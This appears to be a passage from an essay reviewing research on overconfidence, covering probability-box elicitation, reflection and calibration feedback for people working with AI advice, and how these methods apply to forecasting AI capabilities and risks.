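People give ranges that are too narrow partly because they never think about some of the possible values. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tried to prevent this in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* by showing people the full range of outcomes, divided into boxes. Someone forecasting a temperature might see boxes for 40 to 49 degrees, 50 to 59 degrees and so on. They give each box a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.

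The researchers then calculated a 90% range from these probabilities. They started with the most likely box and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%, using only part of the last box if necessary. They compared the hit rates of these ranges with those of 90% ranges that people stated directly.

| Quantity | People | Hit rate, stated ranges | Hit rate, calculated ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
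| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The calculated ranges did better because they were wider, not because people had a better idea of the answer. In the third experiment, they were 36 years wide, compared with 18 for the stated ranges, and their midpoints were no closer to the truth. The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than their numbers of participants suggest, because everyone in each experiment was forecasting the weather for roughly the same few days, and only 24 people in the second one stated a range directly.

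Haran and colleagues also tested whether the exercise changed how people think. In the third experiment, half of the participants stated ordinary ranges after answering eight questions with boxes. Their ranges were 21 years wide on average, compared with 16 for people who hadn't yet seen the boxes. The exercise seemed to make people consider more possibilities, though their ranges were still much narrower than the calculated ones.

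### Wider ranges from more confident people

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, thought the wider ranges might be an artifact. People who see a row of boxes may feel they ought to put something in each, even if they think some outcomes are impossible.

Suppose our evaluator is certain that a model will solve between 51 and 70 tasks out of 100. Asked to divide 100% among ten boxes of possible scores, she puts 40% on 51 to 60 and 44% on 61 to 70. Leaving the other eight boxes empty feels careless, so she puts 2% in each. The method of Haran and colleagues turns these answers into a 90% range of about 36 to 85, which is two and a half times as wide as her original range even though her beliefs haven't changed.

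Many people do fill in boxes this way. In two of Hu and Simmons' studies, some participants first marked every outcome they thought possible, then gave probabilities on the next page. More than 60% of them gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't marked.

Another problem with the original comparison was that the two groups answered different questions. One group stated a range and the other filled in boxes, so the question format could have caused any difference between the ranges. Hu and Simmons therefore asked everyone the same confidence question. Participants guessed, for example, how many points a football team would score. Some then filled in boxes, and everyone estimated the chance that their guess was within five points of the result.

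Hu and Simmons ran ten such studies with more than 11,000 people, on sports results and on other people's preferences. They expected the boxes to reduce confidence, but in most studies the boxes increased it. Nine of the studies included people who gave only a best guess. In eight of these, people who filled in boxes were 2 to 5 points more confident that their guess was right than people who didn't. The difference was statistically significant in five of the eight. In the ninth study, confidence was 1 point lower, which could be due to chance.

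People were already overconfident, and this extra confidence made them more so. In one study, people gave their guesses an average 61% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 38% of the guesses were that close.

Yet in most of the studies that allowed a comparison, Hu and Simmons also found that boxes produced wider 90% ranges, just as Haran and colleagues had. The two findings can both be true because the confidence question measures how likely a person thinks results close to her best guess are, while the width of her range depends on how likely she thinks results far from it are. Suppose the evaluator gives her best guess a 64% chance of being within five tasks of the result, and a 12% chance of being off by more than 15. She is quite sure of her guess, but her 90% range still has to extend more than 15 tasks on either side.

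Hu and Simmons prefer the confidence question partly because it predicted whether people would bet on their guesses, with a correlation of 0.28, while the width of people's ranges hardly did. That comparison favours their own measure, because the bet paid out if the guess was within five points of the result, which is exactly what the confidence question asked about. A bet on the outcome falling far from the guess would have tested the ranges more fairly.

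The stronger objection to the boxes is that they may not really affect later answers. Hu and Simmons retested whether people state wider ranges after practising with boxes, using what they describe as a cleaner design, and found no such effect. Without that effect, there is little evidence that the exercise makes people humbler. It can still help a forecaster who only wants her published ranges to contain the truth more often, because widening a range does this equally well whether or not the reason for widening it is good.

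Hu and Simmons think the boxes raise confidence because people put most of the probability close to their guess and take this as a sign that they were right. Asking for a second-best and third-best guess also tended to raise confidence. Someone who guesses twice, as Herzog and Hertwig recommend, might therefore be slightly more accurate but also too confident. Marking which outcomes were possible, without giving probabilities, lowered confidence slightly in one study but not in two others.

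Contrary reasons may work better than boxes because they give some support to another outcome, while boxes only list it. Some people whose confidence fell after filling in the boxes said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered. Hu and Simmons' participants were all members of the public answering online, so experienced forecasters might react differently.

### Reflecting while working with AI

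In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma, Shi and colleagues compared reflection with feedback. Participants read short profiles of Americans, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main comparison, 241 people did this without help from AI.

One group had to say which details pointed against their answer and why it might be wrong before they stated their confidence. A second group could bet up to ten coins, worth five cents in total, on each answer. A third group started with 20 practice questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their calibration. A fourth group got no help.

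| Technique | Accuracy, compared with no help | Calibration error, compared with no help | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking of the opposite | Higher | Lower | More complex and mentally demanding |
| Betting | Higher | No clear difference | Needs stakes that people care about |
| Feedback | Higher | Lower | 20 extra questions with known answers |

Reflection and feedback both improved calibration. The reflection group had to think of the opposite on every question, while the feedback group practiced beforehand and then got no further help. The feedback group had an unfair advantage in accuracy, because they had seen the answers to 20 similar questions. Because that group received outcome feedback, calibration feedback and extra practice together, we can't tell which of these helped.

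The people who got no help were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the reflection and feedback groups did. So asking people whether a technique has improved their judgment could give the wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues then tested feedback, but not the prompts, with 117 people who did have help from an AI. Each person made a first judgment, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 75% of the time. People who received feedback were better calibrated and were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, while people without feedback did no better than the AI.

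Ma and colleagues also report that feedback reduced under-reliance, which they define as how often people's final answer was wrong when the AI's suggestion was correct. But people who get better at judging incomes will score better on this measure even if they ignore the AI. Feedback made no significant difference on a stricter measure, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It also didn't clearly reduce how often people ended up with the AI's wrong answers. The training seems to have made people better at the task without making them much better at deciding when to believe the AI.

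It did make participants more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This usually helped, but it caused more errors when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. The researchers chose the cases so that seven of the AI's 20 suggestions were of these two kinds, although the AI was well calibrated overall.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they decide, to keep them from accepting a suggestion without thinking. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs, including having people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and making them wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw only the suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Ma and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, since people tended to like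 thinking of the opposite less than the other techniques.

Stating one's own confidence may not be enough. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additional aids. With the suggestion alone, people corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right and gave up 46% of their right answers when it was wrong.

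One aid, which let people enter their own confidence, made them engage more with the decision but didn't significantly improve accuracy or trust. Questions from the AI that encouraged reflection didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Showing people the AI's confidence next to their own significantly improved accuracy. Only 18 people used each aid, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The paper's summary and detailed results are also inconsistent about which other aids worked, so showing the AI's confidence is the only clear success.

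### From your own answers to a model's abilities

Ma and colleagues and Chen and colleagues aimed to improve people's decisions and mostly measured confidence in those decisions. Neither team asked people to estimate how many tasks a model could solve or how dangerous it was. A prompt that corrects people's confidence in their own answers can make their confidence in the AI less accurate. If Lena thinks hard about why her own answer to a tax question may be wrong, she will be more willing to accept the chatbot's answer, whether or not it is right. To judge the chatbot better, she would have to ask why its answer may be wrong.

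Palod and colleagues came closest to testing whether prompts to reflect improve estimates. They showed people arguments for and against an AI's answers. Reading these may have helped people reject wrong answers, but they didn't come up with the arguments themselves. A user who knows nothing about a subject may be unable to think of one good objection, and even people answering general-knowledge questions found this hard.

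Forecasters of AI progress have more to draw on, but they need reasons why an estimate could be too high and why it could be too low. On a two-option question, any reason against the chosen answer favours the other one. But if an evaluator expects a model to solve 60 tasks, it could solve more or fewer. If she lists only obstacles, as many forecasters did for the hacking test Cybench, she may lower an estimate that was already too low. Asking "Why might the score be much higher?" and then "Why might it be much lower?" would at least make her consider both errors.

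Reflection also can't give people facts they don't have. Before 2026, a forecaster could have thought about FrontierMath for hours without suspecting how many of its problems had errors. Someone who had seen audits of other benchmarks might have allowed for errors, which is one reason to combine prompts with feedback.

Prompts to reflect might not be enough to correct people's estimates of AI, even if they worked as well as they did for quiz questions. Listing contrary reasons reduced overconfidence on those questions by 2 to 6 points, whereas people's confidence in the models' answers was off by 26 to 29 points in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments.

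Spreading probability over boxes could make estimates of catastrophic risks worse. Suppose someone thinks the chance of AI causing human extinction is one in a million. If the form has a box for extinction and accepts only whole percentages, she has to choose between 0%, which suggests it can't happen, and 1%, which is 10,000 times her real estimate. A little unwarranted probability at the edges may improve a forecast of a benchmark score by widening a range that was too narrow, but an estimate of extinction risk is itself a small probability at the edge, so the same addition could make it far too high.
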